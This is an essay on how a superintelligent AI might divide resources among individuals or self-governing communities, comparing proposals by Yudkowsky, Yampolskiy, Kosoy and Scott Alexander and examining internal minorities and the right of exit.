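# Individuals or Communities as Holders of Shares, and the Guaranteed Right of Exit

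## Dividing resources instead of merging values: what has to be decided

Aggregation and division are two answers to what a very capable AI system should do for many people who want different things. Aggregation combines their values into one goal, or one ranking of outcomes, that applies to everyone. Division splits resources among several holders, and each holder decides only how to use its own share. The choice matters most if the system is a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain, because it could impose a single goal on society more thoroughly than any government has.

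For example, a religious group might keep Saturday as a day of rest and want a law that closes every shop that day, while a secular group wants a law that lets anyone trade on any day. The two laws cannot both apply on the same street. Under aggregation, the AI has to choose one of them or find a blend, such as closing at noon, which spoils the day of rest and still loses shopkeepers an afternoon of trade. Under division, each group gets its own district and its own law.

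### Why some people would rather divide

The classic proposal for aggregation came from Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The AI would work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up together for longer, and it would act where those wishes agree. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10%. A devout tenth of the population could therefore hold its own against a majority that merely likes convenient shopping. That is kinder to minorities than a plain vote, but the street still ends up with one law, and one of the two groups still loses. (Yudkowsky had floated the rival idea, a share for each person, in 2001.)

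Much of the doubt about aggregation concerns the hope that people's wishes would agree. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call this hope the axiom of rational convergence, which holds that rational people would all arrive at the same ethics given enough time, information and freedom from bias. They think the axiom is optional and probably wrong, and point to disagreements that survive more education and more time to think. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reach a similar view in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, whichever way each of them went, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. If moral reflection works like that, today's broad agreement on health and prosperity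 is little evidence of what people would want after a superintelligence had helped them reflect for the equivalent of millions of years.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the overlap between everyone's preferences shrinks with each person who joins, until only words like "justice" and "welfare" remain, and those are too coarse to specify what a machine should do.

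Merging values also faces a formal difficulty that voting theorists have long known about. Suppose three groups of equal size must agree on a common day of rest. The first prefers Friday, then Saturday, then Sunday. The second prefers Saturday, then Sunday, then Friday, and the third prefers Sunday, then Friday, then Saturday. Two groups out of three prefer Friday to Saturday, two prefer Saturday to Sunday, and two prefer Sunday to Friday. Majority voting therefore produces no winner, and the outcome depends on the rule used to break the deadlock. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), the known limits on combining preferences also apply to current methods of training AI on human feedback.

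The most direct response is to skip merging people's values. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, divides the problem into extracting each person's values, merging them, and building a system that acts on the result. He thinks merging is probably impossible without sacrificing someone's interests, so he proposes that each person live in a simulated universe that a superintelligence fits to that person alone.

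Division can also give each side nearly everything it wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine one group turning the Milky Way into a familiar kind of utopia, while a second group, which wants as much total wellbeing as possible, takes all the other galaxies within reach. Such bargains are harder to find where two groups care about the same thing in incompatible ways. For example, no hybrid act of worship would satisfy worshippers of two different deities. But separate shares are probably about as good for them as any available option, since each would value a blend so little.

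None of this helps people whose wishes concern what others do. If the religious group believes that Saturday trade anywhere offends God, a quiet district of its own will not satisfy it. Yampolskiy claims that personal universes are better for everyone except such people, and warns that some of them may try to sabotage the arrangement. Division also leaves some decisions to be made collectively. Somebody must still set the size of the shares, decide who may hold one, and write the rules that apply across all of them. Those choices bind everybody, so values must still be aggregated, though on fewer questions. Division is a bet that people might agree about a border even if they could never agree about Saturday trading.

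People who plan for superintelligence are still debating this question. In *Viatopia* (2026), a Forethought essay, MacAskill recommends aiming for an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He lists keeping a wide variety of futures possible as one condition that would help. Earlier, in *Better Futures* (2025), he wrote that viatopia is plausibly a state "where many different moral points of view can flourish". A note to the newsletter version of the 2026 essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, gives the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia" as one candidate. In a meta-utopia, many communities pursue their own visions, anyone may leave, and no one may impose a vision on others (Scott Alexander's Archipelago is similar).

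In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) calls meta-utopia arguably the closest thing to a consensus in these circles, and complains that very little research has examined how it would work. Some alignment researchers have made related proposals. Leibo and colleagues want communities to be able to customise the AI systems they use, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) favours oversight by many legitimate centres rather than a single chokepoint. But customising how a system behaves towards a community is a much smaller step than giving that community a share of the world's resources to govern.

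### The powers bundled in a share

A share is the portion of resources, with control over its use, that a holder receives. The holder is the person or community with title to it. Control covers several powers. *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (Schlager and Ostrom, 1992), which draws on research on fisheries, distinguishes five rights: access (entering the resource), withdrawal (taking its products), management (regulating how people use it and improving it), exclusion (deciding who gets access) and alienation (selling or leasing the rights of management and exclusion). Some of these rights are of little use alone, since a person who may not enter the water cannot use a right to take fish. Schlager and Ostrom still treat the five as independent, and different parties often hold different ones.

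One of their cases is the Ayvalik-Haylazli lagoon in Turkey, which the state leases to a fishers' co-operative. The table combines access and withdrawal as "use" and adds the power to take something along when leaving, which matters a great deal here.

| Power | What it allows | Who has it at the lagoon |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Entering and taking fish | Each member of the co-operative |
| Exclusion | Keeping others out | The co-operative, whose members patrol the boundary |
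| Making rules | Saying how, when and where members fish | The co-operative |
| Transfer | Selling or leasing the powers of exclusion and rule-making | Not the fishers; the state remains the lessor |
| Taking along | Keeping a part, or its value, after leaving | Apparently nobody |

The last row is an inference. Members must live in one of three neighbouring villages and must have no wage income, so a fisher who settles elsewhere would presumably lose access and take nothing with them.

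Other fisheries split the bundle of rights differently, so who owns them depends on which right you mean. In Alaska, salmon and herring fishers can sell their permits, but the legislature and a commission decide how many permits exist and what they allow. On the island of Jambudwip in the Bay of Bengal, crews have made their own rules for placing nets (nobody may set one directly in front of or behind another crew's), but they have no authority to turn newcomers away. At Ascension Bay in Mexico, members of a lobster co-operative each hold a patch of the bay and can sell it to other fishers there.

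Schlager and Ostrom's list does not include the power to take something along when leaving. Transfer comes closest, but someone who can only sell needs a buyer, and the community may have a say in who that is. Legal scholars have given leaving more attention. In *The Liberal Commons* (2001), Hanoch Dagan and Michael Heller argue that well-made law can combine the benefits of shared use with individual autonomy and the freedom to leave. A chapter under the same title sets out three spheres of decision: what each individual controls alone, what the group governs democratically, and exit, which the law should design to support cooperation. This suggests that anyone dividing resources on a large scale should treat exit as a separate item from the start.

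So the holder has to be decided separately for each power. A community could farm a piece of land, make the rules for it and keep strangers off it, while nobody may sell it and each member keeps a claim to a part on leaving. A share that the community uses but that follows a member who leaves is called a portable share. Mixtures like this make much of the dispute between shares for individuals and shares for communities look less stark, though I would not say that they end it.

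### Communities, internal minorities and exit

For the purpose of division, a community is a group that makes and enforces rules for its own members. Its charter is the founding statement of those rules and of its form of government. The political theorist Jacob Levy, whose scheme is described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes a group's external rules, which restrict outsiders (such as a ban on outsiders buying Aboriginal land), from its internal rules, which restrict members (such as expulsion for marrying outside the group). Philosophers disagree about internal rules. Will Kymlicka thinks they undermine the autonomy that liberals are meant to defend, while Chandran Kukathas thinks tolerance commits liberals to accepting some of them.

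An internal minority consists of the members whose interests or convictions the community's rules override. The term is used in the debate on group rights and appears in the title of Green's chapter *Internal Minorities and their Rights* (1994). An internal minority may be half the population or more, as when a council of elders makes rules that confine women to the home.

The central conflict is that a community free to live by its own rules is also free to impose them on members who object. In the religious district with its quiet Saturdays, for example, a shopkeeper who has lost the faith may want to open on Saturday. Division protected the group from the secular majority, but it left the shopkeeper facing a religious majority with no secular voters to restrain it.

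Dividing further would help, and Yampolskiy's universe for each person is the furthest division possible. But a person living alone can't have a day on which the whole town rests. Yampolskiy allows that some people may want to share a universe, accepts that it would then fit each of them less well, and adds that they would need a "divorce" option. So even the most individualist scheme needs a right of exit once two people live together.

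Kukathas relies mostly on that option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he recognises no group rights, only individuals' rights to form and leave associations, and wants the state to keep out of a group's internal affairs. The obvious objection is that some groups do not respect the right to leave, and a state that keeps out can do little for their members.

Being "free to leave" can mean having a formal right of exit or a usable one. A formal right means that no one may keep a person in a community by force. A usable right also requires the knowledge, means and destination to leave. If nobody guards the road, the shopkeeper has the formal right, but he lacks a usable one if he has never heard of the other district, owns nothing he can take there, or would not be let in. Whatever he loses by leaving is his exit cost, which can include his family, his standing and his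 faith as well as his property. He might also stay and campaign to change the law, which the literature calls voice.

A division of resources would be fragile without a guarantor to enforce the rules between holders, including the right of exit. The guarantor is the superintelligent system, or the body it backs, that does this. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry in particular about threats. For example, a group that cares nothing for animals could promise to mistreat them in large numbers unless a group that does care hands over some of its resources. They also expect superintelligence to make contracts that nobody can break. A guarantor strong enough to hold every community to its word could also use its power for many other purposes.

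### Ten thousand people and ten communities

In a simplified example, 10,000 people share 10,000 units of resources and live in ten communities of 1,000. A unit can stand for land, energy, computing power or some mixture. In nine of the communities, everybody accepts the rules. In the tenth, 900 members support them and 100 dissent.

If the shares go to individuals in equal parts, each person holds one unit. If they go to communities in proportion to population, each community holds 1,000. Each community's total is the same either way, and in the nine contented communities it may hardly matter who holds the shares. It matters a lot in the tenth, where individual shares would give the 100 dissenters control of 100 units, but community shares under majority rule would give the other 900 members control of all 1,000.

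Under the community scheme, 9,900 of the 10,000 people live under rules they accept. That is far more than a single law for all ten communities could be expected to achieve if their rules conflict. The 100 people who don't accept their community's rules make up 1% of the population and 10% of their own community, so they would lose a vote at either level.

The example makes the scheme look easier than it would be in practice. Real resources don't come in equal units, people object to one rule and cherish another, and many people are children. Turning these numbers into a working arrangement requires at least the following decisions. They depend on one another, since the more people can take with them when they leave, the weaker the case for outsiders to interfere on behalf of those who could leave.

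1. Should each person hold a share, and with which powers over it?
2. Should self-governing communities hold shares instead, or hold some of the powers?
3. What does a person who leaves take along: a full unit, nothing, or something in between?
4. When a community oppresses some of its own members, may anyone outside step in, or is the way out their only protection?
5. What must a right of exit contain so that people can use it?
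6. What does the scheme owe to children, and to others who never chose their community?
7. Which of these protections can a superintelligent guarantor secure, and which lie beyond even its reach?

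## Giving each person a share

If individuals hold the shares, everyone starts with control of some resources, and communities form only when people choose to pool theirs. Proposals for individual shares differ in what each person would receive (matter, a simulated world, or whatever a fair bargain would yield) and in how much company that person would be likely to have.

### A six-billionth of the Solar System

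*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design for a benevolent AI, sketches an early version of this idea. The AI would develop manufacturing at the limit of what physics allows, become something like an operating system for the Solar System, and then offer everyone the same choice. They could upload their minds to computers and receive a six-billionth of the Solar System (about six billion people were alive at the time), or they could stay on Old Earth, perhaps only while they thought it over.

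A six-billionth of the Solar System's mass is about a third of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid, although nearly all of it would be hot gas in the Sun. Yudkowsky reasons that the Earth is a tiny fraction of the Solar System's mass, so it seems fair to leave the planet to the people who stay if they make up at least that fraction of humanity. The fraction is about three millionths, so some 18,000 people would be enough. He does not say whether they would each own a piece of the Earth or own it jointly.

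Uploading raises a new problem for property law, because a person who runs on a computer could make copies very quickly, and each copy would be a new person with a claim to a share. If the AI divided everything up again each time, the fastest copiers and their copies would end up with nearly everything, and humanity might be reduced to poverty within seconds.

In a footnote on property, Yudkowsky describes an AI that divides the available mass once, among the people alive at the start, and then only keeps track of who owns what. Anyone who wants to create a new citizen must give the newcomer a minimum living space, meaning enough matter, energy or computing power to live on. He suggests this minimum might be enough to run a more-than-human mind at full speed, with room for new memories, until the end of the universe or until mining probes return from Alpha Centauri.

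Suppose one of the 10,000 people with one unit each makes 90,000 copies of himself. If the AI redivides equally, each of the 100,000 people gets a tenth of a unit, and the copier and his copies together hold just over 9,000 of the 10,000 units. Under the footnote's rules, with a minimum living space of a hundredth of a unit, he can make at most 99 copies before he is down to the minimum himself. The other 9,999 people each keep their full unit however many copies he makes.

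This rule is fair to the neighbours but less obviously fair to the copies, who start life with a hundredth of what everyone else got for being alive when shares were handed out. A community that has many children would also grow poorer per head than one that has few. The minimum applies only at the moment of creation, so a new citizen could give it all away the next day, which matters once communities start asking for contributions.

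Yudkowsky offered the footnote mainly to show that the copying problem has a solution, and he acknowledged that computing power might become so plentiful that nobody needs a solution. He doubted that the future would consist of many communities side by side, because that future didn't seem strange enough, and he warned that the whole picture could be wrong. He was more confident that such a world would need a single underlying enforcer to stop people from creating minds to torture them.

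### A universe for each person

Yampolskiy's individual simulated universes separate people much more than Yudkowsky's version, in which people own parts of one physical world and may still get in each other's way. Yampolskiy gives each person a separate AI, which is also the world that person lives in. Each AI learns and serves only one person's values, so it doesn't need to merge them with anyone else's.

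The universe adjusts as its owner's values change. It doesn't have to be fair or even pleasant. The owner could choose to be a king, a slave or a villain, and the other inhabitants could be characters who behave like people but have no inner life. The owner might live there as an uploaded mind, or as a biological person with robots looking after their body.

All of this requires an AI that can find out what a person values. Yampolskiy makes the large assumption that somebody will solve that problem, and the journal version of his paper, *Metaverse*, keeps it. He reproduces a hobby project's attempt to word a safe wish for immortality, and expects it to go wrong even though it runs to about 200 words and specifies how fast injuries should heal and which definition of a year applies.

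The first benefit Yampolskiy lists is that no one has to compromise, even on small details that matter to only one person. A simulated world can also let its owner undo actions they regret. And if one of these AIs fails, the damage stays inside one universe instead of threatening all of humanity.

He also lists several limits. Saboteurs might hack other universes or the physical world beneath them. A superintelligence would have to run that physical world and allocate resources among the universes. Nobody knows how living in a "fake" world would affect people's wellbeing, even if they could not tell the difference. Measures of whether a universe satisfies its owner are also hard to design and easy to abuse. He suggests asking owners while they are inside, asking them again after they have watched a recording from outside, and letting them try other universes for comparison.

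Even this scheme leaves some decisions to be made collectively, including whether to give everyone the same amount of resources or as much as they need. A person whose ideal world is a walled garden needs far less computing power than one who wants a galaxy with billions of characters.

Yampolskiy also thinks it would probably be desirable for owners to forget, through some technology, that their world is a simulation, so that they don't feel that nothing around them is real. But people who have forgotten that there is an outside can't decide to go there. They would still have a formal right of exit, but they couldn't use it and wouldn't notice that they couldn't. The tours of other universes that Yampolskiy recommends would work only if something occasionally reminded owners that they were in a simulation, and he doesn't describe such a reminder.

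According to the Lifeboat Foundation's note on an interview with him, he has since argued that people cannot indefinitely control something smarter than they are. This argument threatens the whole arrangement because, if he is right, it's a bad idea to live inside such a thing.

### Private utopias as a lower bound

In 2021 the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy described a version that allows more company, in reply to Wei Dai, who writes about the philosophical side of AI alignment. Dai had suggested that morality, for most people, is largely a competition for status, so an AI that faithfully served people's values might produce a future that Dai would find worse than extinction. Kosoy answered that, given a reasonable way of combining people's wishes, we can at least expect a private utopia for each person, as isolated from the others as that person wants. It could include any number of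 people created by the AI, and groups that agree on a common utopia could share one.

So Kosoy was proposing one bargain that would include everybody's wishes, not separate shares as a rule. Kosoy expects that bargain to produce private utopias at the least.

Dai doubted that isolation would suit people who spend so much of their lives on status and on rivalry between groups. Kosoy's own description of a personal utopia, for example, includes interesting events, more happy endings than unhappy ones, a limit on how bad things can get, and a place for Kosoy near the top in areas where not everybody can be at the top. Only a few people can have such a place in a common world, but everybody can have one in a private world, provided that the AI creates other people to rank below them.

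Dai asked whether people might fill their utopias with low-status inhabitants to lord it over, or with copies of their enemies to punish. Kosoy answered that nobody could simulate an existing person without that person's consent. People could still create new people of low status. Kosoy conceded that this could be bad, but preferred it to a future in which an AI kills everyone.

Kosoy proposed a formal two-stage bargain to protect a hated person from a large bloc that wants to punish a copy of him. The first stage ignores everyone's wishes about other people's experiences. The second counts those wishes but uses the first stage's result as the fallback, which should be a decent one for the hated person. Another participant pointed out that this might not work if someone's own wished-for experience consists of living through the victim's suffering in every detail, and Kosoy agreed that a rigorous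 treatment of such cases would take more theory.

Dai also worried that most private utopias might produce very little value for the resources they use, at least to a utilitarian, who judges a future by the total wellbeing in it. Dai guessed that a future of private utopias lies about midway between extinction and the best possible future on a logarithmic scale. For example, if extinction scores 1 and the best future scores a trillion, the midpoint is a million, which is a millionth of the best score.

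Kosoy replied that hardly anyone is a utilitarian, and wanted an outcome that the vast majority could accept, much better than extinction and not worth starting a war to improve on. Kosoy also saw the private utopias as only a lower bound that is easy to imagine, and thought a good bargain would do better. For example, if Alice's and Bob's utopias each contained something that its owner barely valued and the other person couldn't stand, both would drop those things.

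Dai, who is not a committed utilitarian either, objected that people who are still unsure of their values would want to avoid a future that turns out, after much more thought, to have been a huge disappointment. Dai feared that many people would ask their AI to make them more moral, partly meaning that it should remove their doubts about what they already believe. A private utopia seems ideal for that, since it need not contain anyone who disagrees.

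Kosoy's argument seems sound as a comparison with extinction, but it is less reassuring about the people an AI would create to populate the utopias. Kosoy counts only those alive when the AI starts as parties to the bargain, because the AI has access only to them and its builders need only their support. People who come later get whatever protection the original parties want them to have. Yudkowsky's minimum living space is meagre, but it at least gives newcomers something of their own.

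### What the individual option protects

When each person holds a share and nobody has yet joined a community, nobody can make rules for anybody else, so no original holder is an internal minority. The 100 dissenters in the simplified example begin with no obligations to the other 900. The tenth community can still form, but its first members are the people who want it.

Kosoy gave a good example of why giving each person a share matters. Suppose most people find gay sex disgusting and would prefer that it happened nowhere. Any method that gives more power to majority views then puts gay people at risk. Kosoy would rather accept distasteful things happening far away than live under other people's control, and suspected that most people care much less about distant strangers than they claim.

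If communities form only when people pool their shares, every founding member has also agreed to join. Nozick's thought experiment about utopia shows why this consent might restrain a community. *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) explains that, in the experiment, anyone can create a world by imagining it, and its inhabitants can leave for worlds of their own, all without giving anything up. People then keep moving until they can't imagine a world they would rather live in. A sequel, *The Framework Is Libertarian but Any Community Within It Need Not Be* (2009), describes the result as a competitive market for association, in which nobody stays in a world that takes more from them than it gives.

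Real people with shares would be in a weaker position than Nozick's world-makers, but a far better one than people who own nothing. For example, the shopkeeper who wants to trade on Saturdays could negotiate before he joins the religious district. He might ask to open after sunset, or to run a shop on the edge of the district where few worshippers walk past. The district may agree if it wants his unit and his bread. If it refuses, he keeps his unit and can look elsewhere.

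His bargaining power depends on whether anybody wants him. A district with many devout applicants has no reason to make an exception for him, and he may want to live there more than its residents want to have him.

### Goods that need other people

The world-makers in Nozick's thought experiment can create inhabitants as easily as landscapes. A person with a six-billionth of the Solar System could build a whole town but would still have to persuade people to live in it.

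Many of the best things in life are what the legal philosopher Denise Réaume called participatory goods. Goemans (2018), in *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy*, describes them as public goods that people can enjoy only jointly with others, and asks whether individuals or groups should hold the rights to them. Friendship is a clear example, and so is language, since nobody can hold a conversation alone. Some Jewish prayers require a quorum of ten, and a quiet Saturday requires the cooperation of a whole town.

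Yudkowsky's *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009) gives a reason to doubt that an AI could supply the missing people in the case of romance. He objects that made-to-order partners with no inner life would turn one of the most complicated parts of human existence into a single-player game. Love is complicated because the other person has a mind, with wishes that nobody designed to match one's own. He pictures men retreating to one side of the galaxy and women to the other, each with their perfect artificial partners, and finds this sad. He would rather use a few psychological nudges to make real men and women better suited to each other.

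Sentient companions would avoid that objection, but as Yudkowsky notes, creating sentient beings to play roles in somebody's fantasy raises a new class of objections. The same dilemma applies beyond romance. A believer who asked for a congregation of a thousand would be worshipping alone if its members had no inner life. If they did have one, the believer would have created a thousand people to attend services, and some of them might want to leave.

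That is a strong case against living alone with an obliging machine, but a weaker one against individual shares, because most versions let people pool them. Yudkowsky himself would like humankind to stay together, but admits he can't quite argue that this wish should bind people who don't have it.

A harder problem for individual shares is that a person may be free to found a community but unable to do it. Suppose a district with quiet Saturdays needs 500 residents to support its own school, court and market, and only 300 of the 10,000 people want to live in one. The 300 have all the land and energy they need, but they are 200 residents short.

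The 300 could try to pay outsiders to come. Offering 0.3 units to each of 200 outsiders would cost 60 units, a fifth of everything the 300 own. That might work well enough for the market, where a trader's reasons for coming hardly matter, but it would work badly for the congregation. Paid neighbours may keep their shops closed on Saturday, but they won't believe in the reason for it, and they will probably leave when they get a better offer.

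Even if 600 people want the district, it might still not form, because each of them might be willing to move only after 499 others have, so nobody goes first. A capable AI could fix this quite easily by collecting promises that take effect only once 500 people have signed. But if there are too few believers, it can't create more without tampering with people's minds, which would defeat the purpose.

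Existing communities can fail for the same reason. If a language has 400 speakers and each holds a share, one family might leave for a warmer place and another to be near friends. No departure wrongs anybody, but once enough families have left, the school closes and the remaining children grow up speaking another language. Individual shares protect each speaker's freedom to leave but give nobody a claim that the others should stay. People who care about small languages will see that as a defect, though people who have spent their lives in a community they wanted to leave may see it as the main benefit.

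### Oppression after pooling

Suppose pooling succeeds. A thousand people contribute their thousand units to a new community and unanimously adopt a charter that provides for majority rule and gives the majority control of the common fund. Ten years later, 900 of them vote for a rule that the other 100 find intolerable. The 100 dissenters are now in almost the same position as if the community had held the share from the beginning. The difference is that they once consented to the charter, but that does little to help them now.

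The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* contrasts a right of self-government, which belongs to a group, with a right to fish in certain waters, which can belong to each member separately. Individual shares resemble the fishing right, but a common day of rest or a common school needs something closer to self-government, because somebody must be able to make a decision that also applies to those who voted against it. People who pool their shares to have these things therefore create the kind of authority that can oppress them.

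Members might protect themselves when they join the community. They could lend it their units for ten years at a time, contribute four fifths and keep the rest, or insist on portable shares. These terms would then determine what a dissenter could take when leaving.

But people don't always get good terms, even when they have something to bargain with. If a young man's parents, friends and future wife all belong to a church that demands the whole unit from each member, he will probably hand it over. He is legally free to refuse, but he would lose nearly everyone he knows. A community can also start with generous terms and let the majority change them later, unless the charter rules that out.

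Powerful AI could make bad terms worse by making them permanent. If superintelligence brings contracts that nobody can break, as some expect, a promise to pool shares for ever would last for ever. A guarantor that enforced such promises would let people lose the protection of an individual share by signing once, but refusing to enforce them would make it harder for communities to take on projects that need centuries of reliable funding. One compromise would be to make Yudkowsky's minimum living space a guaranteed minimum for life, which no one could sign away and no charter could reduce, while letting people commit the rest of their shares permanently. This would keep a dissenter from destitution, but it would not give him a fair part of what he helped to build.

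The founders' consent also covers a shrinking fraction of the members. If a community's population doubles every thirty years, the founders make up only about a tenth of it after a century, even if none of them dies or leaves. The other nine tenths never held a full share, never negotiated the terms of joining, and may own nothing beyond the minimum they received when they came into being. Any protection they have must come from the charter their elders wrote or from the rules that the guarantor imposes on every community.

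## Giving self-governing communities a share

A designer could also skip the pooling step and give the shares directly to communities. Each person would then get the right to leave their community instead of a share of the resources. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander sketched a world of this kind in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), which people still use as a reference point more than a decade later.

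Two versions of the essay circulate, both dated 7 June 2014. One starts with an online role-playing game Alexander had invented three years earlier, and the ruler of a city that survived an apocalypse sends out the settlers. In the other, a wizard reveals a new chain of islands. The opening argument is almost the same in both, and later critics and reprints use the wizard version.

### Billboards, donuts and the limits of individual liberty

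Alexander begins with the liberal rule that people may do as they like as long as they harm nobody else. On a strict reading, only violence and theft count as harm, so a tobacco billboard is acceptable. But if people smoke more because of the billboard, some of them will get cancer, and having chosen freely does little to help them.

Alexander's other example is the box of free donuts that colleagues would leave open in the doctors' lounge while he was on a diet. He knew he would give in and eat some. His colleagues probably wouldn't have stopped if he had asked, and even if they had, he would have found another open box somewhere else. A dieter who wants a workplace without donuts and a believer who wants a quiet Saturday both want something reasonable that they can't get through their own choices alone. Alexander doesn't claim that bringing donuts is wrong or that anyone should ban them.

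The obvious remedy is to count indirect harms too, which Alexander calls the loose principle of harm, but almost anybody can describe what they dislike as an indirect harm. An opponent of gay marriage can predict more disease, and an opponent of religious schools can predict that some pupils will grow up to commit hate crimes. The other side then has to show that the prediction is wrong, and such arguments rarely end.

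Alexander thinks liberalism worked because it made some of these arguments unnecessary. Catholics and Protestants could stop banning each other without first settling whose doctrine was true. If every freedom depends on winning a dispute about the moral fabric of society, powerful groups will win most disputes and go back to oppressing the others. He worries about social pressure as much as law, because gay people in hostile towns often have more to fear from their neighbours than the courts.

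Alexander's argument requires only that some indirect harms are real, which is hard to deny in the case of tobacco. It holds even if some alleged harms are not real, and Alexander himself has disputed some claims about the effects of sexist media. A society with a single set of rules must either ignore the real indirect harms or let the majority police them, and neither choice is attractive.

### Islands, charters and UniGov

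In the thought experiment, the wizard offers a map and a free ship to anyone who can gather enough like-minded friends to start a self-sustaining colony. Conservatives start towns with only wholesome films, social justice activists start towns where nobody uses slurs, and enthusiasts for capitalism start towns without business regulation. Dieters start towns where nobody may leave an open box of donuts in the doctors' lounge.

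Most communities have a charter and invite only people who agree with it. The government could be a direct democracy or an absolute monarchy. The wizard doesn't want to rule the islands himself, so he gets the communities to set up a united government, called UniGov, with these main tasks:

- **War:** Every community contributes to a joint military, which stops anyone who tries to invade another community.
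- **Cross-border harm:** If one community's carbon emissions threaten others, UniGov makes it stop, by force if necessary.
- **Unwanted media:** Each community decides how much contact it has with the outside, and nobody may broadcast at it or import things it doesn't want.
- **Exit:** Anyone who wants to leave can go to a UniGov embassy, ask for a free ticket and fly out the next day. If a community uses any coercion to keep people, UniGov destroys it.
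- **A place to go:** UniGov runs the capital, which admits everybody.
- **New colonies:** Leavers who find enough supporters get a ship of their own and may settle uninhabited land.

UniGov also regulates how communities bring up children and taxes some of the people who leave.

The community holds nearly all the powers in the bundle. It uses the island, makes the rules and can turn away immigrants. (Alexander doesn't mention whether it could sell the island.) A resident has a ticket and whatever vote the charter provides, which may be none under an absolute monarch. The 100 dissenters in the simplified example could move to the capital, join another community that accepts them, or found their own if 100 people are enough to sustain one.

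That last option works because the Archipelago has spare land. If communities already hold all 10,000 units, a new colony has nowhere to settle. A designer could reserve 1,000 units for later colonies, enough for ten groups of 100 dissenters at one unit per person. An eleventh group would have to join an existing community or wait for someone to give up land. In a real future the frontier could be far larger, but it would still run out if the first settlers could claim all of it.

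Alexander's UniGov also has at least five tasks besides protecting the right of exit, and several of them require judgement. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* (2026), a Substack post, nevertheless presents it as a model of a central body whose only task is protecting that right, and compares it with the international agency that tries to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The post sensibly recommends keeping such bodies narrow so that nobody can use them to push other causes.

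Cross-border harm is the most awkward of these. Carbon is a fairly easy case because scientists can measure it. But residents of a strict religious island might complain that the casino on the next island tempts their young men, whose gambling debts are ruining families at home. UniGov would have to decide whether this counts as harm, which is the kind of dispute about indirect harm that the islands were supposed to end. There would be fewer such disputes than in a single society, since most of what people do would affect only their own island, but someone would still have to settle the rest for everyone.

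The rule on media lets a community keep out broadcasts that most of its members hate, but it also lets the community's rulers keep out a newspaper that some members want to read. The charter might therefore forbid a dissenter from learning what life is like elsewhere.

### Bargaining with people who can leave

Alexander notes that libertarians and conservatives could both claim the Archipelago as their utopia. Libertarians would like a government that does little beyond keeping the peace, and Robert Nozick proposed a similar framework for utopia. In *Subversive Innovation*, Max Borders considers that framework Nozick's most important contribution. Conservatives could build small towns where everybody shares the same values and goes to the same church. The essay has found readers on the right. Cave Complex's *Patchwork, A Reader* reprints it alongside pieces by the blogger Mencius Moldbug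 and the investor Peter Thiel.

Alexander calls the Archipelago a liberal utopia, even a leftist one, for three reasons. First, it extends the usual liberal answer to disagreement to whole communities. Liberalism lets people with different values live as they like side by side, and the Archipelago lets communities do the same.

A self-governing community also gives reformers a place to practise ideals that a whole country will never adopt. Alexander mentions activists who want society to stop treating thin people as more attractive and to stop talking about diets in public. He sympathises but expects them to fail, and he isn't sure how to determine whether they have a right to what they demand. In a community of their own, they could live by these norms without settling that question.

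His most important reason concerns oppression. People on the left tend to see oppression as built into a society and very hard to remove, so Alexander suggests giving its victims a way to escape. If workers can leave for free, a factory's owners will have to offer them something to stay, such as the right to form a union, so the right of exit could protect even people who never use it. He grants that it's unfair to make victims leave their homes, but thinks being able to get away is a big improvement when nobody has managed to stop the oppression.

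This works only if the oppressors need the people they oppress. In the factory they do, because production stops when the workers leave. But suppose machines do nearly all the work in the tenth community. If the 100 dissenters leave with nothing, the remaining 900 still have 1,000 units, so each person's part rises from 1 unit to about 1.11. A majority that cares mainly about resources would be happy to see the dissenters go, and might even make their lives unpleasant so they leave sooner.

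This is a serious problem for a designer planning for very capable AI, which would probably make most people's labour much less valuable to their neighbours. Some communities would still want to keep their members for other reasons. A congregation might care about the souls of those who leave, a community preserving its language needs speakers, and one running a school needs pupils. Members of such communities would have influence by threatening to leave, although a community that badly wants to keep people may also be the most tempted to pressure them into staying.

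### Free to leave, but staying

Alexander doubts that exit would do as much as this argument requires. He quotes his earlier essay against a group of right-wing bloggers who treated exit rights as a cure for bad government. He points out that Americans already have such rights, since they can get a passport fairly cheaply, move to any country that will admit them, and even give up their citizenship. Yet almost no Americans move to Canada for its policies, even though many say they prefer those policies and the country is next door, English-speaking, and about as rich.

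Moving within the United States is even easier. The fifty states have different taxes, schools and gun laws, and you only need to drive to one and rent a room. Yet Alexander points out that few people use this right of exit to choose a state for its politics, apart from small efforts such as the Free State Project, which encourages libertarians to move to New Hampshire. Competition for residents hasn't pushed the states towards similar policies either.

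He thinks people stay because of their property, friends, families and jobs. The only exceptions are very poor refugees, who have nothing to lose, and very rich people, who can live anywhere. Governments don't much want to attract the refugees, and the rich already keep their money in tax shelters. A free plane ticket would change little for everyone else, because the fare is usually one of the smallest obstacles to moving.

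But the evidence on American migration is less damaging than it looks. Most Americans who complain about their government are not badly oppressed by it, so their staying may show only that leaving would be worse for them than what they complain about. Many more people left when the oppression was severe. Alexander himself mentions the Jews who left Eastern Europe for America, the Black Americans who left the South, and the gay people who moved from hostile areas to friendlier cities. The two sets of cases are consistent if people leave only when conditions are bad enough to outweigh everything they would lose.

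That would still limit what exit can do in the Archipelago. Exit would probably protect people from the worst communities, but a majority could make life quite unpleasant for members with deep roots before many of them left. The shopkeeper who wants to open on Saturdays won't leave his friends and his family's house over one day's trade, and the other residents know that.

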